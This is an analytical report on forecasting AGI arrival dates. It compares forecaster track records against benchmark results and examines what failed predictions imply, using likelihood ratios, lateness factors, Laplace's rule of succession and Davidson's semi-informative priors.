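Unlike LEAP, Metaculus gives a fairly clear figure for the example's deadline. In mid-2026 its forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 26 March 2028, so their chance for the end of 2027 must have been a little lower. They thought weakly general AI slightly more likely than not by then. At the start of 2025, they had given general AI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026, which has passed without it. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event a 25% chance of happening by some date, the date will pass without it three times out of four.

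About 1,900 people have answered the harder question, but they chose to do so, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to take part. Who chooses to answer can affect the median, as another question on the site illustrates. It asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence will arrive, and its median was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the median for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, but superintelligence shouldn't come before general AI. The likely explanation is that only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, and they may well be the most excited ones.

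Metaculus is also not independent of the other forecasts. Its users list the AI Futures Project's November 2026 post, which gives about even odds of AGI before 2028, as an important factor for the harder question. If forecasters change their dates after reading the post, the two sources shouldn't count as separate evidence.

### Forecasts from 2025 against the results

Todd made the clearest comparison of the groups in October 2026, when he checked forecasts from the previous eighteen months. He sits on the LEAP panel and included his own forecasts.

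| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, more than most expected | 40% at the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average in every group | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate | Most: about 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in the spring of 2026 |
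| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

AI came close to the time-horizon forecasts almost at once. When the LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, just short of both medians with more than seven months left. The experts also thought the time horizon would not reach 8 hours until 2030. In October, Todd thought his forecast of 6 hours by the end of 2026 was on track.

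Todd ranks superforecasters and the general public last, with AI experts somewhat better but still underestimating the pace of progress. He thinks his own forecasts were too low because progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Many others probably did the same. If so, the five rows of the table largely reflect one shared mistake.

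The heads of AI companies erred slightly in the other direction, expecting advances too soon. Todd finds that their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate as predictions for the next six to eighteen months. This is a reason not to dismiss them as salesmen, but it mostly concerns the near future, and their dates for AGI haven't been tested in the same way. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in early 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AGI would probably come before the end of Donald Trump's presidency, which runs until January 2029.

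The middle of Amodei's "2026 or 2027" was about two years away when he spoke. Todd's rule would stretch those two years to between two and six, so the AI Amodei described would arrive between the start of 2027 and the start of 2031. Someone could trust the company leaders as much as Todd's results allow and still think that AGI will probably miss the deadline of 31 December 2027.

Not every group underestimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who answered an online survey about 2025, most of whom had found it through social media or an AI newsletter. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, while the respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey had given 2047 for the same definition. The 2030 forecast was made later, but much of the gap must be due to the difference in who answered.

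| Test | Score when they forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

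Yet even these enthusiasts expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of only $16 billion by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, predicting that about 2% of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, when only 0.6% did.

An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar split in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Errors in AI forecasting are therefore not all in the same direction, even among the same people in the same year.

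### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

The best direct test found no evidence that a group that underestimates benchmark scores is also likely to put AGI too late. Epoch AI split its 421 forecasters into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group forecast higher scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. Accuracy on the 2025 benchmarks therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's AGI dates.

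People who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who thinks AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how well high benchmark scores indicate AI's ability to do real work. Someone with Erdil's view can keep the same forecast for AGI even as AI passes more tests.

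In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' forecasts for HLMI were also only loosely connected to their forecasts for particular tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, their expected dates for 32 tasks moved earlier by one year on average, while their expected date for HLMI moved earlier by thirteen years. The change in the HLMI forecast therefore didn't come mainly from new views about when AI would be able to do tasks such as folding laundry or writing a hit song.

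In August 2025, Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it reached 94% in about thirteen months, roughly five times as fast. If that error carried over in full, and everything on the way to AGI went five times as fast as LEAP's experts expected in the spring of 2026, their conditional median would move from 2050 to early 2031, and the 20% chance they gave for 2039 would apply to early 2029. AGI by the end of 2027 would still be unlikely. This correction is also too large, because FrontierMath was one of the worst misses, and by the spring of 2026 the experts had already seen AI do much better on it than they had expected.

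A correction of this kind also treats AGI like another benchmark. AGI depends on the last necessary ability to arrive, whereas benchmarks mostly measure the abilities AI is acquiring fastest. If AI masters nine parts of a job five times sooner than expected and the tenth part on schedule, it can do the whole job no sooner than expected. The forecasters who expect AGI before 2028 reply that AI good enough at programming and mathematics will speed up research on the tenth part too.

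## What failed predictions imply for the next date

People go on naming new dates. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a news report from November, says that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop. A common reply to such claims is an argument from history:

1. Every date for AGI that has passed went by without AGI.
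2. The end of 2027 is another date for AGI.
3. So the end of 2027 will go by without AGI too.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who helped develop modern deep learning, said in April that human-level AI is almost certainly harder than people think, because over seventy years "it's always been much harder than we thought" (Brown University, 2026). A forum post called *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* also gives well-known forecasters' earlier wrong dates as one of its reasons, along with stock prices and the lack of any clear effect on productivity.

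A run of failures can't prove that the next date will fail, so a sensible forecaster would use it to argue only that AGI by the end of 2027 is very unlikely. Even that claim needs more than examples to support it. Scott Alexander complains on Astral Codex Ten that people tell him fears about AI will prove groundless because fears about coffee did. He answers that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. One groundless fear proves nothing unless most such fears are groundless, and anyone who looks for one will find it. The argument about AGI dates seems to escape this objection because all the expired dates failed, so nobody has to pick the examples.

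### Why every expired date has failed

Until AGI arrives, every predicted arrival date that passes counts as a failure, so the failure rate would be 100% even in the month before arrival. The failure rate is therefore uninformative about the next date, and the sceptics' perfect record is uninformative for the same reason.

Suppose a station announcer says "five more minutes" every five minutes, and is wrong every time except the last. After eleven wrong announcements, passengers would be right to stop listening to her, but wrong to conclude from her mistakes that the train isn't coming.

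Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a forecasting rule by asking whether it would still have worked if history had gone a little differently. If someone had built AGI in 2015, the rule "AGI dates always fail" would have been wrong in the only case that mattered, despite having a perfect record until the day before.

In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a corrected version of the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used, the median date by which people thought AGI more likely than not is 2037. About half of the predictions are therefore for dates more than a decade away, so it is not true that most AGI predictions have failed.

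### How many independent failures there are

The 95 predictions are weaker evidence than 95 independent ones would be, because many of them share the same mistake. About 70% of the individual forecasts that Muehlhauser sorted came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, the futurists of the 1990s mailing lists, and the people in one series of interviews. The groups also overlap socially. The organisation that paid for the search had also created the website where most of the interviews appeared, and one of the organisation's founders was among the futurists.

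People in the same circle tend to reason from the same premise. Some of the first AI scientists believed that whoever understood chess would understand the core of human thought. The three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992 all extrapolated computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. If a shared premise is wrong, all the forecasts that depend on it fail together, and counting them separately counts the same mistake several times.

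Statisticians have a formula for this. If *n* cases all have the same correlation *r* with one another, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent cases. With 95 predictions and a correlation of 0.2, that is 95 / 19.8, or about five. With a correlation of 0.5 it is about two. Nobody has measured the correlation between AGI predictions, so these values are only illustrations, but the difference they make is large. Even if all 95 dates had expired, and even without the problem of selection, this is how high the success rate of such predictions could be and still fit the record at the usual 95% confidence level:

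| Independent failures, with no successes | Highest success rate that fits |
|---|---|
| 95 | 3% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 2 | 78% |

### Choosing the comparable cases

The argument also assumes that "AGI dates" is the right reference class, but several others are about as reasonable. The State of AI Report's entry "AGI 2027" could also be classed as a one-year forecast by people who have published and graded 69 others. Musk's end-of-2027 date could be classed as a forecast by the head of an AI company, and Marcus's "no AGI" as a forecast by someone who, by his own count, got 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions about 2025 right.

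| Reference class | Record | Chance of AGI by the end of 2027, if the record carries over |
|---|---|---|
| AGI dates that have fallen due | All failed | Near 0% |
| Company heads' forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger has settled | 0 of 3 right | Near 0%, but from three cases |
| Marcus's high-confidence predictions for 2025 | 16 of 17 right | 6% |
| State of AI Report's one-year forecasts | 33 of 69 right, 13 partly right | 48% |
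| The same report's forecasts about research | 10 of 18 right, 3 partly right | 56% |

The last two figures are not credible. Most of those 69 forecasts were about events that were already close, such as a company going public or a new model topping a leaderboard, and a few predicted that something would not happen. The forecast most like a prediction of AGI, that self-improving AI agents would far outdo earlier systems in a complex environment by 2024, was wrong. Marcus's figure has the same weakness in the other direction, since predicting that agents will be unreliable next year is a different task from predicting when AGI will arrive.

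Widening the reference class beyond AGI predictions doesn't help much. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reviewed forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found many too imprecise to judge.

Choosing people with good records doesn't settle the date either, because they disagree. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls people he knew who staked their careers on AI becoming hugely important, among them Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic. Matthews thought it was a bad bet and now says he misjudged it. Their record is a reason to listen to them, but predicting that AI would matter is different from predicting the year AGI will arrive.

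One class of failed predictions points the opposite way. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, notes that people kept predicting that AI was about to hit a wall, and it never did (Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). By the logic of the argument from history, the next predicted wall won't appear either, and AI will keep advancing through 2027. If that conclusion is too quick, so is the argument against AGI dates. Alexander makes a more general point about biases, which is that for every supposed tendency to worry too much, somebody can name a tendency to worry too little.

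One way to handle the disagreement is to average the classes, but the result then depends mostly on the weights. Suppose a forecaster takes 1% from the record of AGI dates and 48% from the State of AI Report. If the report gets a tenth of the weight, the average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 48%, or about 6%. If it gets a fifth, the average is about 10%. A small change in how relevant the forecaster finds a class of easy forecasts nearly doubles the answer, while the failed AGI dates contribute less than one percentage point either way.

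### What one more prediction adds

How much a prediction should change the reader's mind depends on its likelihood ratio. An illustrative prior of 10% that AGI will arrive within a year is equivalent to odds of 1 to 9.

Suppose readers put the chance that AGI will arrive within a year at 10%, and then a well-known person, Lena, announces that it will. How much their estimate should change depends on how often she would announce this if it were true and how often she would if it were false. If she would do so 50% of the time when it is true, and readers think she would raise a false alarm only 10% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 5. The odds then rise from 1:9 to 5:9, and the chance of AGI rises from 10% to about 36%.

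Over twelve years, Lena has announced AGI five times, and it never came. Her rate of false alarms therefore looks more like 5 in 12, or 42%, which makes the ratio 50 / 42, or about 1.2. The odds after her next announcement are 1.2 to 9, a chance of about 12%.

| Likelihood ratio of the prediction | Chance of AGI, from a prior of 10% |
|---|---|
| 5 | 36% |
| 1.2 | 12% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5% |

Lena's failures have left her with almost no influence. A reader who used to trust her should lower their estimate from 36% to 12%, but a reader who always ignored her already had an estimate of 10% and has no reason to go lower. Failed predictions discredit the predictor, so they are a reason to move back toward the prior, but not below it. The argument from history mistakenly treats an unreliable prediction of AGI as a reliable prediction of no AGI.

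For AGI dates in general, a ratio near 1 seems right. In the corrected dataset, AI Impacts finds that predictions from before and after 2000 put AGI about the same number of years ahead, although AGI was closer in 2010 than in 1985. People who say "about twenty years" in both periods aren't responding much to how near AGI is.

Published predictions also skew early because of who makes them and which ones get published. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* finds that the median AGI researcher expects AGI around two decades earlier than other AI researchers do. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that a bias toward publishing early dates moves the median earlier by less than another decade. The original collection also left out some predictions that AI would *not* arrive by a given date, which are needed for comparison. Early dates would therefore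 keep being published even if AGI were far off.

A change of mind can be stronger evidence than a prediction someone makes habitually. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and expected them to need another decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. This is more informative than a breakthrough announcement from someone who makes one every year, although Karpathy was talking about coding tools, not AGI. Wiblin cautions that moods about AI have swung wildly since 2021, partly for reasons unrelated to the technology. If ten people independently make predictions that each have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio is about 6, which raises the chance from 10% to 41%. If they have all read the same post, the chance rises only to about 12%.

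### When failures should lower the estimate

The reader should sometimes end up below the prior, most simply when the prior was already based partly on the predictions. If someone estimated 10% partly by deferring to company heads, and would have said 4% otherwise, then learning that the company heads' dates are worthless should lower the estimate to 4%.

Another possibility is that people predict AGI *more* often when it is far away, which would give a ratio below 1. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, said in the early 1980s that when funding had been hard to get, he and other researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". A company that is making fast progress may not need to boast. ZN.UA's *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, notes that Sam Altman's August 2026 statement that OpenAI might have AGI internally by the end of the year came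 amid executive departures, security problems and a lost lead. If such statements were twice as likely from a company in difficulty as from one on the verge of AGI, and difficulty meant that AGI was far off, the ratio would be 0.5 and the chance would fall to 5%. But a company on the verge of AGI would also have good reason to say so, and nobody has shown that such statements come mainly from companies in difficulty.

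A failed prediction can also be evidence against the theory behind it, unless the date was only a guess. Moravec's failed prediction, for example, is evidence that hardware alone isn't enough for AGI, because the computing power he expected did arrive. A forecaster whose 10% estimate is based on hardware growth should therefore lower it.

### Measuring how late the predictions were

A tally of failed predictions counts one that came true a month late the same as one still unfulfilled after sixty years. Dividing the actual wait by the predicted wait gives a *lateness factor*, which preserves the difference. A factor of 1 means the event arrived on time, 2 means it took twice as long as predicted, and anything below 1 means it came early.

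The table includes both AGI dates and narrower predictions. Its first four rows come from Asterisk, which compared the predictions in the 2016 survey of AI researchers with what had happened up to shortly after ChatGPT's release.

| Prediction | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Lateness factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes simple algorithms in Python | 10 years | 5 years | 0.5 |
| AI beats experts at open-ended factual questions | 10 years | 6 years | 0.6 |
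| AI learns to sort very long lists | 5 years | 6 years | 1.2 |
| AI beats the best *Angry Birds* players | 4 years | Over 6 years | Over 1.5 |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code | 3 to 6 months | 18 months, at Anthropic | 3 to 6 |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any one human | 20 months | At least 32 months | At least 1.6 |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any human work | 20 years | At least 66 years | At least 3.3 |
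| Good, 1962: intelligence explosion | 16 years | At least 64 years | At least 4 |

AI Forecast Ledger marks Amodei's prediction as missed, but at Anthropic, at least, it came true late. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, and the company's securities filing that autumn put the September share above 90%. Reaching that level took three to six times as long as Amodei had predicted.

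Todd's finding about company leaders, that their six-month predictions suited the next six to eighteen months, amounts to a factor between 1 and 3. Applied to a claim in early December 2026 that AGI will arrive "within twelve months", it gives these dates:

| Lateness factor | AGI arrives by |
|---|---|
| 1 | December 2027 |
| 1.5 | June 2028 |
| 2 | December 2028 |
| 3 | December 2029 |

A claim beats the deadline of 31 December 2027 only if it comes true almost exactly on time. If every lateness factor between 1 and 3 is equally likely, the chance of that is about 4%. So the lateness method, like a tally of failures, favours "no AGI by 31 December 2027". But the tally suggests that a claim about 2029 will also fail, whereas a lateness factor of at most 3 makes AGI certain by the end of 2029.

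That certainty is a reason to distrust the method. For AGI itself, all the factors are minimums that are still growing, and Simon's and Good's have already passed 3. The range of 1 to 3 comes from narrower, near-term predictions. Multiplying also produces earlier dates for bolder forecasters. In August, Altman gave OpenAI about four months. Tripling that would put AGI at OpenAI by late August 2027, well before the deadline, only because he named an earlier date. A lateness factor is useful only if the forecaster's earlier claims were about as difficult and as far off as the new one, and no one has such a record for AGI.

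### Old causes and new methods

LeCun's remark about seventy years is a stronger argument if it is about why predictions failed. An observer can see whether predictors have reasons to exaggerate, and whether researchers keep running into unexpected problems, without knowing how close AGI is. The selection problem therefore doesn't weaken this version of the argument.

Both causes persist. In Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs*, LeCun says company heads have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". Winston described the same temptation among researchers who needed grants.

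The unexpected problems are just as well documented. The inventor Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found it in a state of "explosive growth". When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, because methods that had worked in simple demonstrations didn't seem to work on larger tasks. A 1982 article in *Fortune* used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of seeing a simple program work and assuming that a useful, intelligent machine is already on the way. Anyone who estimates the time to AGI by adding up the known obstacles will leave out those nobody has met yet, so the estimate will be too short. This is a good reason to move a forecaster's dates later, but it doesn't determine how much later.

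The best reply, in Wiblin's review, is that AI has recently surprised people by advancing faster than expected. In late 2025, prominent critics held that AI couldn't do significant jobs until it could learn continually from experience or was redesigned in some other major way. Within two months, AI agents were good enough for programmers to hand them whole projects. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made any progress on the supposed obstacles. Developers had used more data, computing power and reinforcement learning. He also points to an index of about 40 benchmarks that has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024 as before, and to customers who spend tens of billions of dollars a year on the products. Simon and Good had no comparable trend to measure and no product to sell. Even in their day, Claude Shannon thought prophecies were often "far too conservative", because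 people extrapolate linearly while technology grows exponentially.

Wiblin isn't fully persuaded by his own evidence. METR's rule of thumb is that when AI succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. More attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes. An average that doubles every few months can therefore rise for a long time while AI remains unable to do some necessary kind of work, as LeCun would expect.

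The dispute is over whether the remaining obstacles to AGI need what Armstrong and colleagues call *grind* or *insight*. Grind is work that more people and money can reliably get done, and managers can predict fairly well how long it takes. Insight requires a new idea, and nobody can predict when it will come. Armstrong and colleagues gave the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still an open problem when they wrote in 2014. The obstacles to useful coding agents turned out to need mostly grind. If the same is true of the tasks that AI never completes, a modest lateness factor is a fair correction to the early dates. If even one of those tasks needs a new idea, the time to AGI depends on when a person or an AI has it.

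## The chance per year when only past failure is known

Nobody can say when someone will have a new idea, but we can estimate the chance of AGI in a given year from how many years researchers have tried without achieving it. This estimate does not use the failed predictions as evidence. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, researchers will have tried for 70 years by the end of 2026.

### Laplace's rule

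The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the *rule of succession*, assumes that the event has the same unknown chance every day, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any observations. Applied to AGI, the rule assumes that each year of research has the same unknown chance of success, *p*.

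The rule follows from a simple picture. Throw a white ball at random onto a line that runs from 0 to 1, and let its position be *p*. Then throw a black ball for each year of research, and count the year as a success if the black ball lands to the left of the white one, which happens with probability *p*. If *n* years pass without AGI, the white ball is the leftmost of *n* + 1 balls. Each ball is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the chance of this is 1/(*n* + 1). For another *m* years to pass without AGI, the white ball has to be the leftmost of *n* + *m* + 1 balls, which has a chance of 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second chance by the first gives

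chance of no AGI in the next *m* years = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, after *n* years without AGI, the chance that the next year also passes without it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the chance that AGI arrives that year is 1/(*n* + 2). After 70 years, that is 1/72.

| Period | Chance of no AGI | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| Next three years | 95.9% | 4.1% |
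| Next ten years | 87.7% | 12.3% |

The example's deadline is thirteen months away rather than twelve, which raises the first figure to about 1.5%.

### Even odds in the first year

Before any research has been done, *n* is 0 and the rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson calculates that in 1956 the rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Even Herbert Simon's optimistic forecast allowed twenty years. Seventy years of failure have since lowered the rule's estimate a lot, but it is still too high because it started too high.

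Laplace's rule gives anything an even chance of lasting about as long again as it already has. Davidson gives the example of someone who sees a month-old building and guesses, as the rule implies, that it will stand for another month. Anyone who knows that most buildings stand for decades should ignore the rule. Similarly, people knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

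The result also depends on what counts as a trial. If each trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first decade falls from 91% to 83%, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction that removes this dependence. If an event hasn't happened in *n* years, the corrected rule gives it a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m*) of happening in the next *m* years. After 70 years without AGI, this is 1/71 for AGI next year, so the length of a trial hardly matters by then.

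The estimate depends much more on whether a trial is a period of time or an amount of research. Starting from the end of 2020, Laplace's rule with yearly trials gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. When Davidson instead counted each year of one researcher's work as a trial, the rule gave 71%, because the field was growing so fast that a large share of all the trials would fall in those sixteen years.

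Laplace's rule also assigns zero probability to AGI being impossible. According to the formula, the chance of no AGI shrinks towards zero as *m* grows, so AGI is certain to arrive eventually.

### Davidson's correction

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard each year only how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that AGI doesn't exist yet. He asks what this person should believe, and calls the answer a *semi-informative prior* because it uses common sense about research projects but no knowledge of how AI works or what it can do. By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

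He replaces Laplace's 50% with a *first-trial probability*, *f*, which is the chance that the first year of research succeeds. After *n* years without AGI, the chance for the next year is

1 / (1/*f* + *n*).

With *f* = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule again. Davidson prefers *f* = 1/300, which gives a chance of 1/(300 + 70) = 1/370, or about 0.27%, for the next year. He thinks any *f* between 1/1000 and 1/100 is reasonable.

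| *f* | Median wait, as seen in 1956 | AGI next year | AGI in three years | AGI in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99 years | 0.59% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 0.27% | 0.81% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 0.09% | 0.28% | 0.93% |

The 70 years of failure have little effect on these numbers. With *f* = 1/300, they lower the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%, because someone who expected AGI to take about three centuries shouldn't be surprised that it didn't arrive in the first 70 years. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures lower the chance from 50% to 1.4%. So people who argue that AGI is very unlikely soon because researchers have tried for so long are mostly relying on their initial belief about how hard AGI is to build.

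Davidson's full formula also includes a setting for how quickly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. He divides *n* by a number that he usually sets to 1. Setting it to 0.5 doubles the weight of each failure and lowers the chance for next year to 1/440, or 0.23%. He rejects much more extreme values. With 0.1, a yearly chance that started at 1 in 100 would fall to 1 in 600 after fifty years without success, although fifty failures in a row are not very surprising at that starting chance.

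Davidson also allows for the possibility that AGI can't be built, which becomes more likely with every year of failure. Someone who gave this a 20% chance in 1956 and otherwise used *f* = 1/300 would have raised it to 23% by 2020. With *f* = 1/10 they would have raised it to 67%, because someone who expected AGI within a decade or so should have begun to doubt that it was possible. He finds such a large increase implausible and takes it as a reason to keep *f* below 1/20.

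### Where 1/300 comes from

The choice of *f* affects the result more than anything else in the calculation, and Davidson admits that his evidence for it is weak. He looked at four classes of comparable cases.

| Comparable cases | What they suggest for *f* | Davidson's view of their relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Between 1/3000 and 1/50, cautiously 1/300 | Most informative |
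| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class, a supplement called *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* lists major achievements and how long they took. In 1930 physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force, and by 1945 they had built an atom bomb. Steam engines took much longer, from the first commercial one in 1712 to 1860, when steam reached 80% of the power supplied in the United States. The list's average was 78 years, which on its own would suggest an *f* between 1/100 and 1/50.

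Davidson lowered this to 1/300, mainly because the list contained only successes. Nobody would have thought to include a field that had worked on a problem for eighty years without success, and he made a threefold cut for this bias. He also thought that AGI might be harder than the other achievements, or might require thousands of specialised systems instead of one invention. The 1/300 figure implies a 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years of research, which he said felt roughly right for a cautious estimate. The historical cases therefore limit the range, but choosing a figure within it requires judgement.

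The conjectures have the best data, since mathematicians record when they pose a problem and when they solve it. AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. But that rate comes from a time when only people solved conjectures, so it is now probably too low even for mathematics. Any historical rate can become outdated in this way.

### Counting effort instead of years

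A handful of people worked on AI in 1956 and many thousands do now, so a calendar year of research should count for more today. Davidson therefore also defined a trial in two other ways, as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI and as a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. He used percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much effort AGI needs. On this view, going from 1,000 to 2,000 years of work is as likely to be enough as going from a million to two million.

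To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each trial is a doubling of computing power, that there have been 60 doublings so far, and that *f* is 1/300 per doubling. The chance that the next doubling produces AGI is then 1/360, or 0.28%. If computing power doubles once next year, this is also the chance for the year. If it doubles three times, the year contains three trials, and the chance rises to about 0.83%.

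To count trials by researchers' work, Davidson assumed that a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, as American research as a whole did between 1930 and 2014. He estimated from the number of published papers that AI research was growing by about 11% a year. AI research therefore completes about 2.6 times as many trials a year as a typical field. This raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. The increase was smaller than 2.6 times because faster growth also means that more trials have already failed. The same assumptions give about 0.5% for 2027.

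Computing power was harder to include, because Davidson had to decide how much a doubling of it should count. One method used an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, which found that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 44 in seven years. The total amount of AI research roughly doubled over the same period. Since 44 is about five and a half doublings, he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power.

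His other method, based on biology, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time developers used as much computation as a human brain performs in its first thirty years, which he put at 10<sup>24</sup> basic operations. An alternative version used the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, which he put at 10<sup>41</sup>. The second figure is a hundred thousand trillion times the first, so the biological comparison does little to narrow the estimate.

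These are his results for the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given that it hadn't arrived by the end of 2020:

| Trials | Low *f* | Central *f* | High *f* | High *f*, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson then combined the methods, giving 30% of the weight to each kind of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He lowered the weight of any method that implied AGI would probably arrive before 2020. His overall estimate of the chance of AGI was 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. If AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, the estimate for arrival by 2036 fell to 4.6%. That averages a little over 0.4% a year over the eleven years from 2026 to 2036.

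Some of the inputs are now out of date. The central estimate assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2036, which looks low compared with what the largest AI companies now earn. More spending would mean more trials before 2036, and so a higher chance of AGI by then.

### Objections and replies

Davidson's method ignores what AI can and can't do. His isolated observer would give the same chance for 2027 whether AI was solving open problems in mathematics or still losing at chess, as long as the numbers of researchers and computers were the same. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes the questions the method sets aside, such as which problems remain and how the best systems compare with AGI. Davidson agrees that for some people this is the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought his near-term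 figures were too high because AI was so far from running a company or doing scientific research. The case for lowering them is much less clear now that AI does some research and progress has sped up.

The method is also insensitive to the exact definition of AGI. Davidson's definition requires AI to cost no more than a human, while the example in this report allows five times as much. That difference could easily determine whether a system counts as AGI in 2027, but nobody can say whether it should change *f* from 1/300 to 1/280.

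The choice of start year makes little difference when *f* = 1/300 and trials are yearly. Someone could object that 1956 is arbitrary and argue for 1945, when the first general-purpose digital computer was built, or for about 2000, when a very large buyer could first afford computing power comparable to a brain's. Davidson's estimate for 2036 is 4.1% counting from 1945, 4.2% from 1956 and 4.8% from 2000. Starting later can only remove failures, so no start date can raise the chance for next year above 1/300. The start year matters more when *f* is high, as the last column of his results shows.

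A sceptic could start counting failures in 5000 BC, arguing that people have wanted to automate their work since then. If every year since then counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 0.22%. Davidson also tried weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, because a year in the Bronze Age produced far less new technology than a year does now. The whole period before 1956 then counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate went back up to around 3%.

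The assumption of a constant chance per trial is harder to defend. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a forum discussion, objects that technology improves, so AGI should become more likely over time. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of Davidson's report, doubts that a "first trial" with its own probability makes sense, and calls the approach useless. AGI certainly couldn't have arrived in 1957, whatever chance the formula gives for that year.

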